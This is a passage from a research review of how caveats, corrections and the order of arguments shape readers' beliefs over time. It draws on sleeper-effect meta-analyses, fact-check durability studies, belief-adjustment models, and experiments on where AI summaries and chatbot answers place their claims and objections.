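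When the cue appeared directly below the message on the same screen, the effects were 0.13 and 0.09, neither of them significant. The researchers suspected that people could glance at the cue before reading, or still have the conclusion in mind when they reached the cue, so that it worked as if it came with the message. That would favor keeping a caveat close to its claim. But the larger effect at two screens' distance did not hold up, so the experiments do not show that distance makes a caveat fade faster.

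In later experiments, the researchers made the message more memorable by asking people to write down its best argument. They also drew attention to the cue by asking people to rate the source's trustworthiness. The results were still weak. One experiment showed a small effect of borderline significance, the next showed none, and in a third, agreement rose at first and then fell.

The last experiment had a much longer delay and repeated a 1978 study by Gruder and colleagues. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day work week, reading each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. In a note, the editor said that a new study had shown the conclusion to be false. The article also contained phrases meant to provoke resistance, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe". Of 400 students, 294 answered the opinion questions again by telephone about six weeks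 later.

| What students read | Agreement right after reading | Change over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Long article, then the note | Close to students who had not read it | +0.30 |
| 300-word version, then the note | Close to students who had not read it | +0.23 (not significant) |
| The note, then the long article | Moderately higher | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Long article without the note | Highest | Significant fall |

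The note after the long article cancelled the article's influence at first, but some of that influence had returned six weeks later. By then, only 8.4% of the students could correctly report what the note contained. This supports the idea that order matters, and Pratkanis and colleagues give it as a main reason for preferring differential decay. They acknowledge that a version of dissociation could also explain the result if placing the cue last weakens its link to the message.

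The result is weak support for putting caveats first. Students who read the note first were already more persuaded at the immediate test, and their opinions then stayed about the same. The note had less effect on them from the start, so there was less of it to fade. The experiment also used only one topic, and Gruder and colleagues had found no sleeper effect with a second message, about a traffic law. The note gave almost no evidence for its correction, so a fuller explanation might have lasted longer.

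### What the experiments show together

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, including most of the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues. On average, agreement with a message that came with a discounting cue rose by a d of 0.08 between the first test and the later one. People who had read no message moved in the same direction by the same amount, so the average result is no evidence that messages gain influence over time. Their influence did last better with a discounting cue than without one, as agreement with messages from a credible source fell by 0.21.

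The effect was larger when the cue came last and readers were willing and able to think about the message:

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message read once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message read more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| High knowledge of the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The effect was also 0.26 when the cue came last and the topic mattered to readers personally. Informed and interested readers are the most susceptible because a message can only regain influence if the reader absorbed its arguments, and a skimming reader has little to remember. This suggests that a closing caveat in an AI answer is most likely to fade for people who study the answer carefully, such as someone deciding whether to buy a supplement. People usually read such an answer once, though, so the better guide may be the 0.11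 in the first row, which is small and not clearly different from zero.

Order seems to affect when people are persuaded more than how persuaded they end up. In the data sets where the cue came last and readers were able and motivated, they initially agreed with the message only 0.11 more than people who had not read it, compared with 0.29 in the other data sets. If the first group then rises by about 0.25 and the second hardly changes, both end up at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. This calculation is rough because the figures come from partly different data sets, but it gives little reason to expect that moving a caveat to the top would help readers in the long run.

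A message also rebounded more when the cue had suppressed it more at first. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that this may partly be a statistical necessity, since a message that is already persuasive has less room to gain. Even so, an immediate test can be most misleading about the caveats that seem to work best. The length of the delay made no detectable difference, which is compatible with differential decay because the net influence can rise and then fall. In the vitamin C example, it is 0.34 after one week and again after six.

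In the 11 data sets that measured memory for the cue, the sleeper effect was smaller when more people could recall or recognize it. Disclaimers led to a larger effect (0.22) than untrustworthy sources did (0.02), partly because the disclaimers always came after the message.

Most of these experiments kept the cue apart from the arguments. An AI answer often mixes the two, as when a sentence in the middle of a paragraph limits the claim before it. The meta-analysis includes only one study that mixed them, Papageorgis (1963). He inserted reservations into the body of two messages, one about the role of chance in finding oil and one about life expectancy in cities. Agreement changed by −0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and neither change was significant. The true effects could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the study does not show whether a caveat lasts longer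 when it is placed among the arguments.

Small samples are a problem throughout this research. The typical group that read a discounting cue had 27 people, too few to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably. The more recent *Reviving the Sleeper Effect* (Riffat, 2024) varied whether 200 people saw the cue before or after a message and tested them again a week later. The predicted sleeper effect did not appear, but Riffat attributes the absence of any change over time to how the attitude scores were standardized, so the result is weak evidence on whether the effect exists.

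### How long corrections last

Full corrections also wear off, which Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) call belief regression. People update their beliefs very well at first, then drift back toward what they believed before the correction. This can look like a sleeper effect in the data, because agreement with the claim rises over time in both. But in belief regression an old belief returns, while in a sleeper effect a new message gains influence.

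*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Reminders made them last longer. One of the two experiments corrected claims that Kamala Harris hoped to defund the police and that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare. The effects of those fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*.

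The reminders only asked people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the fact-check. Even so, people who received them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. This suggests that some people still remembered the correction but needed a prompt to use it, which fits dissociation better than complete forgetting. Rich and Zaragoza found that belief in a false report rose over two days even though people still remembered the correction, which also suggests dissociation.

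Other corrections have lasted longer. In *Do Corrective Effects Last?*, an experiment on beliefs about immigration in the United States, the effects were detectable up to four weeks after the first message and lasted longer when the correction was repeated. The truth-sandwich and myth-first corrections of cancer claims still worked after two weeks. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes similarly mixed results from other research. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still improved beliefs two weeks later, while the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada were gone within weeks. Maertens and colleagues found that inoculation also fades over weeks.

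Remembering that there was a correction seems to be important. In their two headline experiments, one with a delayed test after a week and the other after a month, Wahlheim and colleagues asked people how confident they were that a headline had been corrected. High confidence was associated with lasting improvements in belief, and lower confidence with smaller improvements. This is only a correlation, but it may explain why the format that gave both the false and the true detail worked best, since it also produced the most confident recognition of corrections.

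Labels without an explanation may fade especially quickly. The week-long experiment with one-word headline tags found only small lasting effects, and *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that fake-news warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned. The "FALSE" tags that Ecker and colleagues tested also lost most of their benefit within a week. A short caveat in an AI answer is more like these labels than like a detailed correction.

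### AI conversations, days and months later

The longest-lasting result with AI comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants told GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed and why. The model answered their reasons with evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, such as from 80 to 64 on the study's 100-point scale. When the researchers surveyed participants in the first of their two studies again after ten days and two months, the effect remained. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

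*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some figures hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers said a reanalysis supported their findings. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data for 2,044 conspiracy believers and still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months.

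Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked instead whether such conversations teach people to spot false news on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

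With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items, which people judged right after using the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fake ones. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could easily be due to chance. The decline therefore seems to have mostly gone by the start of the next session. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue could explain it.

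The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. It also doesn't show whether the corrections lasted. The second and third sessions included two items from the session before, which could have helped answer that, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. They found that people whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate before receiving help (r = −0.31). This is weak evidence against putting the verdict first, because the researchers examined many conversation strategies and some correlations would appear by chance.

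Jaidka and colleagues tested a chatbot on misinformation made of real photographs with false captions, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The chatbot guided people through questions about the image, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict. Other participants read a written explanation, saw only links to sources, or received no fact-check.

Immediately afterwards, people who had used the chatbot judged claims slightly more accurately than the control group (d = 0.097). The written explanation and the links did not significantly affect accuracy, though all three interventions made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, none of the groups had an advantage over the control group. On a five-point scale, the chatbot group's accuracy had fallen by 0.10 points more than the control group's, enough to cancel the original gain of about 0.07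 points.

The researchers think people trusted the chatbot's verdict without learning to check claims themselves. They also see signs that the chatbot left some people worse off, because accuracy in India fell even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The evidence for harm is weak. Across all three countries, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In Singapore it appeared only for claims people had seen before, and in the United States there was no consistent decline. Chance explains this pattern at least as plausibly as the two different mechanisms the researchers propose, because their test found no evidence that the effects differed by country.

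### Why some gains last

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the delayed tests measured different things. Costello and colleagues asked people again about the conspiracy theory they had discussed. Rani and colleagues tested whether people could judge new items, and Jaidka and colleagues tested a mixture of new and repeated ones. A person can remember why one photograph has a false caption without getting better at checking others. For an AI answer about vitamin C, what usually matters is whether the reader still has an accurate belief about vitamin C, so the conspiracy study is the closest comparison.

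A larger initial effect is also easier to detect later. An effect of about 0.1 is hard to detect even immediately, and if half of it disappears in a week, few experiments could distinguish the rest from zero. The conspiracy conversations had a much larger initial effect, so even after a substantial loss, the remainder would have been measurable.

The content of the conversations probably helped as well. Rani and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which the effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Under the Knowledge Revision Components framework, evidence that answers a person's own reasons should also be easier to recall when those reasons come to mind again. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans just after the July 2024 attempt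 to assassinate Donald Trump. A tailored conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs (d = 0.38) compared with a conversation on another topic or a fixed fact sheet. That comparison shows only an immediate advantage, and no experiment has yet isolated which part of a conversation makes its effect last.

What people hear afterwards may matter as much as what they remember. Someone who reads a fact-check about a presidential candidate during a campaign will probably hear the false claim again, which makes it more familiar and may bring new arguments for it. An old conspiracy claim may come up less often. This could be one reason the effects of the Trump and Harris fact-checks weakened within a week while those of the conspiracy conversations lasted for two months, but the studies differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

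None of the AI conversation studies compared the same counterevidence in different positions. Participants began with a claim and then discussed the evidence about it, rather than reading an answer that argued for a claim and added a caveat at the end. The sleeper-effect experiments are closer to that kind of answer, and they suggest that the risk is greatest when a long, convincing case is followed by a short reason to doubt it.

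For such an answer, giving the caveat more content is probably more useful than moving it. An answer that argues for a gram of vitamin C a day could end in either of these ways:

> The evidence for this is limited.

> In trials, people who took a gram or more a day caught about as many colds as people on a placebo.

The first caveat gives the reader little to remember except a vague doubt. The second includes the dose and the result that contradicts the claim, so the reader is more likely to recall it when a question about high doses comes up later.

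## Does order matter when both sides have a real case?

When a question has good arguments on both sides, the answer has no false claim to correct. Experiments suggest that order makes little difference when people read both sides before forming an opinion. If they form an opinion after each side, the side they read last tends to have more influence. Most of these experiments measured opinions right after reading, so there is little evidence on whether order affects opinions days or weeks later.

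Whether to take vitamin C once a cold has started is a question of this kind. An answer could begin with the case for it:

> Adults in one large trial benefited from taking 8 grams of vitamin C when their symptoms began, and the vitamin is cheap and safe. But seven comparisons where people started taking it after their first symptoms showed no consistent effect.

It could also begin with the case against:

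> In seven comparisons, taking vitamin C after the first symptoms had no consistent effect. But adults in one large trial benefited from taking 8 grams when their symptoms began, and the vitamin is cheap and safe.

Both versions give the same facts, but some readers would probably take the one that ends with the successful trial as a mild recommendation.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

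Most research on two-sided messages is about persuasion. In 1949, Carl Hovland and colleagues published a study of messages about the American war against Japan. A one-sided message was more convincing to people who already agreed with it, and a two-sided message to people who disagreed.

Later reviews found that it matters more whether the message answers the objections it raises. Suppose a writer argues that schools should start an hour later. A non-refutational message only admits that this would disrupt the bus timetable. A refutational message adds that the buses could run their other routes first. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found that refutational messages persuade more than one-sided ones, and that non-refutational messages persuade less. The results fit the idea that people discount a message that seems to hide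 the other side, but not the idea that the audience's starting opinion decides which kind of message works better.

Daniel O'Keefe reached the same conclusion about refutation in a 1999 meta-analysis of 107 studies. The differences are probably small, like those for most writing choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed. Advertising is a partial exception to the rule about unanswered objections, because ads that admit a drawback can make the advertiser seem more credible and people more willing to buy.

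These reviews contain much less about order. A reply has to follow the objection it answers, but the pair can come before, after or among the supporting arguments. A meta-analyst can compare studies that used different orders, but those studies also differ in topic, audience and the quality of the arguments. Some recent experiments changed the order while keeping the text roughly the same, though they moved an acknowledgment of the reader's view rather than a refuted objection.

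### Acknowledging the reader's side

The psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty study people with strong opinions, especially moral ones. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes their earlier experiments. Among people who read a one-sided message, those whose opinions rested more on morality were less open to the opposing view. This relationship disappeared among people who read a two-sided message.

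In 2024, Xu and Petty reported experiments with 1,548 people that included a test of order. The message argued against the reader's position but acknowledged a point in favor of that position. This acknowledgment made people more open to the opposing view mainly when it came at the end. Xu and Petty concluded that the end is generally the better place for it.

This result may depend on how the messages were worded. Those that began with the acknowledgment also included the words "Before explaining why wearing face masks is important", so readers who opposed masks knew from the first sentence that the concession was a preliminary to an argument against their view. Without that announcement, an opening acknowledgment might have worked better.

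The other reason is that the researchers measured openness, not change of opinion. People can find a message fair and still reject its conclusion. Silicon Canals reports an experiment by Hwangpo and colleagues, who recruited 579 American adults and tested two ways of framing a counterargument. The framings changed how the encounter felt, but neither shifted opinions more than the counterargument alone.

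In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) measured belief directly in three experiments in Germany with 1,124 people who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Participants read one text about individual studies that support homeopathy and another about the scientific consensus that it is no better than a placebo. Unlike vitamin C for a new cold, homeopathy is not an open question, because the consensus is clear. But the experiments are still a useful test of two-sided messages, because the supportive studies exist and the texts did not refute them one by one.

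In the first two experiments, participants rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy after each text. In the third, some groups gave no rating between the texts. The table shows how many more people said homeopathy does not work when the supportive studies came first than when the consensus came first.

| Experiment | Rating between the texts | Advantage of putting the supportive studies first |
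|---|---|---|
| 1 (286 people) | Yes | 16 percentage points |
| 2 (322 people) | Yes | 15 points |
| 3 (516 people) | Yes | 18 points |
| 3 | No | −3 points (not significant) |

The numbers of people include groups that read only the consensus or no text about homeopathy.

Order therefore had a fairly large effect, but only when people stopped halfway to give a rating. Liekefett and Becker attribute this to a desire for consistency. People who had just read about the supportive studies rated the research as more trustworthy (5.61 on a seven-point scale in the third experiment) than those who had just read about the consensus (5.01). Dismissing the research's overall conclusion would then have been inconsistent with their rating. People who read the consensus first could more easily protect their belief by rating the research as untrustworthy.

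The difference between the results with and without the rating was statistically significant (p = 0.012), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The result without the rating comes from two groups of roughly 100 people, so the true effect of order could be several points in either direction. It is still the closest match to reading a short AI answer, because readers seldom stop in the middle to state an opinion.

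People have more chances to commit to a view in a conversation with a chatbot. A believer in homeopathy might ask for studies in its favor, reply that the research looks solid, and only then ask what scientists think overall. That user has made much the same commitment as the participants who gave a rating. Liekefett and Becker suggest that a moderator could create the same effect in a discussion by asking for an opinion at that point.

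The two-sided texts did not persuade more people than the consensus alone. In the third experiment, the consensus alone changed the most minds, and all but one of the four two-sided versions were significantly less effective. The exception put the supportive studies first and asked readers for a rating between the texts. This agrees with the meta-analyses, because the two-sided texts answered the supportive studies only indirectly, by pointing to the wider evidence.

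Other experiments have found that order matters even without a rating. Liekefett and Becker cite a 2024 study by Wang and Huang about in-person classes during the pandemic. A message that challenged people's views changed those views more when it followed a message that affirmed them. Some of the messages told a story and others did not, which may have contributed to the result.

### How delay changes the advantage

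In 1925, Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion" after finding that the arguments people encountered first influenced their final position more. Hovland and his colleagues at Yale later tested this in many experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found primacy, others found recency (more influence for what came last), and some found neither.

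Norman Miller and Donald Campbell proposed in 1959 that much of the disagreement came from timing. They rearranged the transcript of a civil trial into one block for the plaintiff and one for the defense. Some participants received both blocks in one session, and others received them a week apart. The researchers measured opinions either immediately after the second block or a week later.

| Time between the two sides | Time between the last side and the test | Side with more influence |
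|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | One week | First |
| One week | None | Last |
| One week | One week | Neither |

Forgetting can explain this pattern, because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If someone reads the defense's case a week after the plaintiff's and decides at once, the plaintiff's case has faded and the defense's is fresh. If they read one right after the other and decide a week later, both have faded by about the same amount. The defense has then lost the advantage of being read last, so any lasting benefit the plaintiff has from being read first can affect the decision.

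An AI answer usually gives both sides together, and the reader may not use it until later. By then, the side that came first may have a slight advantage. Someone who reads about vitamin C in October might remember the opening argument better when they catch a cold in November. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes largely from one old experiment that used a long courtroom transcript. Readers may not forget enough of a two- or three-sentence answer for order to matter.

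How carefully people read also seems to affect which side benefits. In 1994, Haugtvedt and Wegener found that when people thought hard about two opposing messages, the first had more influence, but when they gave them little thought, the second did. People who think carefully about the first side form a firmer opinion, which they can use to argue against the second. People who think less have no firm opinion to defend, and they remember the last message most easily.

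### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known mathematical account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts with some degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the formula as:

C_k = C_(k−1) + w_k × (s(e_k) − R)

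Here C_k is the strength of belief after the k-th piece of evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The term s(e_k) is how strong the evidence seems, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and w_k is the weight it receives. When people simply judge whether evidence supports or opposes a claim, R is 0 and s(e_k) ranges from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on what the person already believes:

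- For evidence against the claim, w_k = C_(k−1).
- For evidence in favor, w_k = 1 − C_(k−1).

Evidence against a claim removes a share of the existing belief, while evidence for it removes a share of the remaining doubt. Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* that a stronger belief therefore loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information. This assumes that the person is fully sensitive to evidence, and a less sensitive person makes smaller adjustments.

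Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 on whether vitamin C helps once a cold has started. The answer gives one argument for and one against, each with a strength of 0.6. If the argument for comes first, the reader's belief rises and then falls:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32

If the argument against comes first, it falls and then rises:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68

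The same two arguments leave a reader fairly doubtful if the opposing argument comes last and fairly convinced if the supporting one does. The last argument has more effect because the first has already moved the reader's belief in the other direction. For example, an opposing argument can lower belief more from 0.80 than from 0.5.

The size of this gap follows a simple rule. Call the starting belief C, the strength of the argument for a, and the strength of the argument against b. The two final beliefs are:

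- For, then against: C(1 − a)(1 − b) + a(1 − b)
- Against, then for: C(1 − a)(1 − b) + a

The difference between the two results is a × b. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whatever the starting belief. With two weak arguments of 0.2, the difference is only 0.04. Under this model, order should therefore matter most when both sides have a strong case.

A reader who followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, would show no such gap. Suppose the supporting argument multiplies the claim's odds by four and the opposing argument divides them by four. Starting from 0.5, the supporting argument raises the probability to 0.80, as in the example. The opposing argument then returns it to 0.5 rather than lowering it to 0.32. In the opposite order, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.20 and back to 0.5.

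A 1993 test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found that later evidence had more influence when pieces of evidence conflicted, and that this recency effect was larger when the pieces were further apart in value. Training meant to help people understand the task did not eliminate the effect. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner and colleagues (2024) showed people a series of invented study results about a hypothesis and also found that they gave more weight to the latest result than to earlier ones.

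### Judging once, at the end

The calculation above assumes that the reader updates after each argument. The model's prediction changes if the reader judges only after reading both. The reader then combines the arguments and adjusts the starting belief once. Two opposing arguments of equal strength cancel out, so the reader stays at 0.5 in either order.

Order can still matter if the reader gives an argument more weight because of where it appears. Suppose attention declines, so that the first argument gets 60% of the weight and the second gets 40%. If the supporting argument comes first, the combined strength is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the reader's belief becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. If the order is reversed, it becomes 0.44. The gap is now 0.12 instead of 0.36, and it favors the first argument instead of the last.

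Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy of this kind for short, simple material that people judge once at the end. For complex material, they predicted recency even when people give their opinion only at the end. Holding many arguments in mind is difficult, so people update as they go.

Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), tested this with a complex case. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal trial with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Others estimated it once after reading all of one side's evidence and again after reading all of the other side's.

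Among people who judged every piece of evidence, those who read the prosecution's evidence last put the probability of guilt at 67% on average, compared with 48% for those who read the defense's evidence last. Their verdicts differed in the same direction. Among people who judged each side as a whole, order made no detectable difference, although Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted that later evidence would have more influence when the material was this complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants fitted the evidence into a coherent story of what had happened, so the order in which they read it mattered less.

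In a follow-up with 93 people, participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the other side's as a whole. The average estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defense last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that recency depends on how people judge the later evidence. However, each group in these comparisons had only about 40 to 50 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than d = 0.6. The experiments show that judging piece by piece makes recency stronger, but they can't show that recency disappears when people judge the evidence as a whole.

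The homeopathy experiments fit this account too. Participants gave a rating between the two texts, which encouraged them to form a judgment at that point. That should strengthen recency, and the consensus did have more influence when it came last. Liekefett and Becker acknowledge that this could explain their result, along with the desire for consistency. Both explanations lead to similar advice for an ordinary answer. Someone who reads both sides in one short paragraph is closer to judging once, so either order is acceptable. Someone who asks for the arguments for a policy in one turn and the arguments against it in the next may update twice. The chatbot could then briefly restate the supporting arguments when it gives the opposing ones, so that the user weighs them together.

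### What readers infer from the order

Readers can also infer from the order which argument the writer considers more important. "The apartment is lovely, but it's expensive" sounds like a reason not to rent it, while "The apartment is expensive, but it's lovely" sounds like a reason to rent it, even though the facts are the same.

Eric Igou and Herbert Bless studied this kind of inference in *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003). They built on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people follow unspoken rules in conversation and expect others to do the same. In three studies, an argument had the most influence in the position where people expected the most important one. When the researchers gave people reason to think this expectation did not apply, the order effect disappeared.

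In one study in *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, Igou presented an argument for and an argument against, from either one communicator or two. He reports that the last argument had more influence only when both came from the same communicator. The order may be informative when one person chooses which point to leave until last, but with two people it may only show who spoke first. This result is hard to explain by memory alone, because the last argument was equally recent in both cases.

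A later experiment, reported in Igou and Bless's *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007), supports the same explanation. Readers saw an argument in the expected position as more important, and this perceived importance statistically accounted for the argument's greater influence on their opinions. When the researchers discredited the expectation, order again had no reliable effect.

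An AI answer resembles the case with a single communicator because it gives the arguments on both sides in one voice. Igou thinks people make these inferences largely automatically, so they may make them about a chatbot even if they doubt that it chose the order for a reason. A reader could then take the last argument about vitamin C as the chatbot's real opinion.

But readers may have learned to expect something different from AI answers. If a chatbot usually gives its conclusion first and ends with routine caveats, its users may treat the opening as the important part and skim the end. The same reasoning would predict primacy in that case. Layout could matter as well. Two lists headed "For" and "Against" look like a catalogue, in which one side has to come first, whereas two clauses joined by "but" sound like a conclusion. Igou and Bless studied human communication, and the participants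 in their product experiments had no earlier opinions about the products. Their work explains why order might matter in an AI answer, but not whether readers would give more weight to what comes first or last.

Readers can also draw conclusions from how weak an argument is. Barnett and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which two contestants could see five sticks and a judge could not. One contestant wanted the judge to think the sticks were longer than five inches on average, and the other wanted the opposite. Each could show only one stick. If the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick, the stick itself is slight evidence for that side. But a judge who expects contestants to show their best evidence can infer that none of the other sticks is longer than six inches.

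Weak evidence for a side reduced belief in it only among the 67% of the 723 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. Their average belief in that side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the average for the other participants stayed at 50.1.

This is a risk for an answer that includes a weak objection just to appear balanced. If the only argument it gives against a treatment is that the tablets taste unpleasant, a reader may conclude that there is no serious objection. Similarly, in Xu and Petty's earlier experiments, a two-sided message that conceded only a trivial point, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises, worked no better than a one-sided message. Putting a weak argument in the best position would not help much, because the reader needs to see the strongest one.

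### Persuading and informing

In most of these experiments, a message succeeds if it moves people toward the writer's position. That is a reasonable measure for an advertiser or a health campaign, but when a question has a real case on both sides, an AI answer should leave readers with a belief that matches the evidence, whichever way that moves them.

Messages that mention objections without refuting them persuade less than one-sided messages, which gives an advocate a reason to leave out objections that have no good answer. But if an objection is sound, readers should be less convinced after reading it, so a drop in persuasion can be a success for someone trying to inform them. An answer that recommended vitamin C for a new cold and left out the seven inconsistent comparisons might persuade more people, but it would leave them too confident.

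Liekefett and Becker face this problem with homeopathy. In their third experiment, stating only the consensus persuaded the most people, but they still see reasons to mention the supportive studies. Mentioning them gives a more honest account of the research, and a believer in homeopathy may bring them up anyway, so it would help to have discussed them already. An answer could also explain why a few positive studies do not outweigh the rest of the evidence, which the texts in the experiment did only indirectly.

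Asking people to say they trust the research before showing them its unwelcome conclusion may change more minds. But part of the effect comes from people not wanting to contradict themselves, which has no bearing on whether homeopathy works. A salesperson could use the same technique to support a false claim, so a chatbot that aims to inform has little reason to use it, even when the conclusion is correct.

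When the goal is to inform, a better test is whether readers reach the same view in both orders. In the vitamin C example, a researcher could give each version to a different group and ask how likely the vitamin is to shorten a cold that has already started. Since both groups received the same evidence, a gap between their answers would be a fault in the text. But both groups could be equally overconfident, so the researcher would also need to compare their answers with what the trials support. A week later, the researcher would need to ask which arguments they remember on each side.

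A writer can reduce the role of order by stating how the arguments compare:

> Vitamin C might help once a cold has started, but the evidence is inconsistent. Adults in one large trial benefited from taking 8 grams when their symptoms began, but there was no consistent effect across seven comparisons. Trying it is reasonable because it is cheap and safe, but skipping it is also reasonable.

Readers of this version do not have to guess from the last sentence which argument the writer found stronger. Igou and Bless's work suggests that this should weaken the effect of order, because the order effects they found depended on what people inferred about importance. The summary also influences readers, so it needs to reflect the evidence accurately. If it called the trials "promising", for example, reordering the arguments would do little to correct that impression.

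## What have experiments with AI answers found about placement?

The two main experiments that moved an AI summary found that it had more influence when people saw it earlier. But they moved the whole summary relative to search results or product reviews, not an objection within it, and they measured opinions within minutes. No experiment appears to have reordered a claim and its objections inside a single AI answer and tested readers again days or weeks later. Other studies offer indirect evidence, because they added warnings or opposing arguments to an answer or changed when people could use the AI.

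### An AI summary at the top or in the middle of a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

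Right after viewing the page, participants rated the topic on six-point scales, such as from harmful to beneficial. They also reported how likely they were to take actions such as drinking raw milk, and whether they supported a related policy. The table shows how far each outcome shifted toward the summary's position, as an effect size (d).

| | Benefits summary compared with none | Harms summary compared with none | Benefits summary at top compared with middle | Harms summary at top compared with middle |
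|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Position had a significant effect on attitudes when the researchers tested both kinds of summary together (p = 0.021). Combining the first and last pairs of columns suggests that a summary in the middle of the page had roughly two thirds of the effect of one at the top if it described benefits, and roughly half if it described harms.

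Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support, but this doesn't show that it changes only attitudes. Each group had about 400 people, and the researchers had planned the experiment to detect effects of 0.2 or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 on intentions.

Xu and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they receive. A simpler explanation is that more people read the top of a page than the middle. The researchers asked only those who said they had read the summary to rate its usefulness. Judging by the number of ratings, about a quarter of the people shown a summary had skipped it or not noticed it. If more of these people were in the groups with the summary in the middle, that could produce the difference without anchoring.

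The experiment most closely resembles an AI answer that opens with a one-sided case and puts mixed evidence further down. Its results suggest that the later evidence does not fully cancel the effect of the opening, at least in the first few minutes. The comparison is imperfect because an AI summary stands out from a list of search results, whereas the paragraphs of an answer look alike and seem to come from the same source.

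### An AI summary before or after product reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans about four products sold on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the product description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the four reviews before the summary. After each step, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

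The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgments. The reviews were also either positive or negative, so the two sources sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far ratings moved in its direction right after people read it.

By this measure, the AI summary shifted attitudes by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, the summary left attitude ratings unchanged in 46% of cases, and the reviews left them unchanged in 23%.

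Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on whichever source they saw first, and that only reviews could shift them once they had anchored. But a source seen first can move opinion more simply because the reader has less other information to weigh it against.

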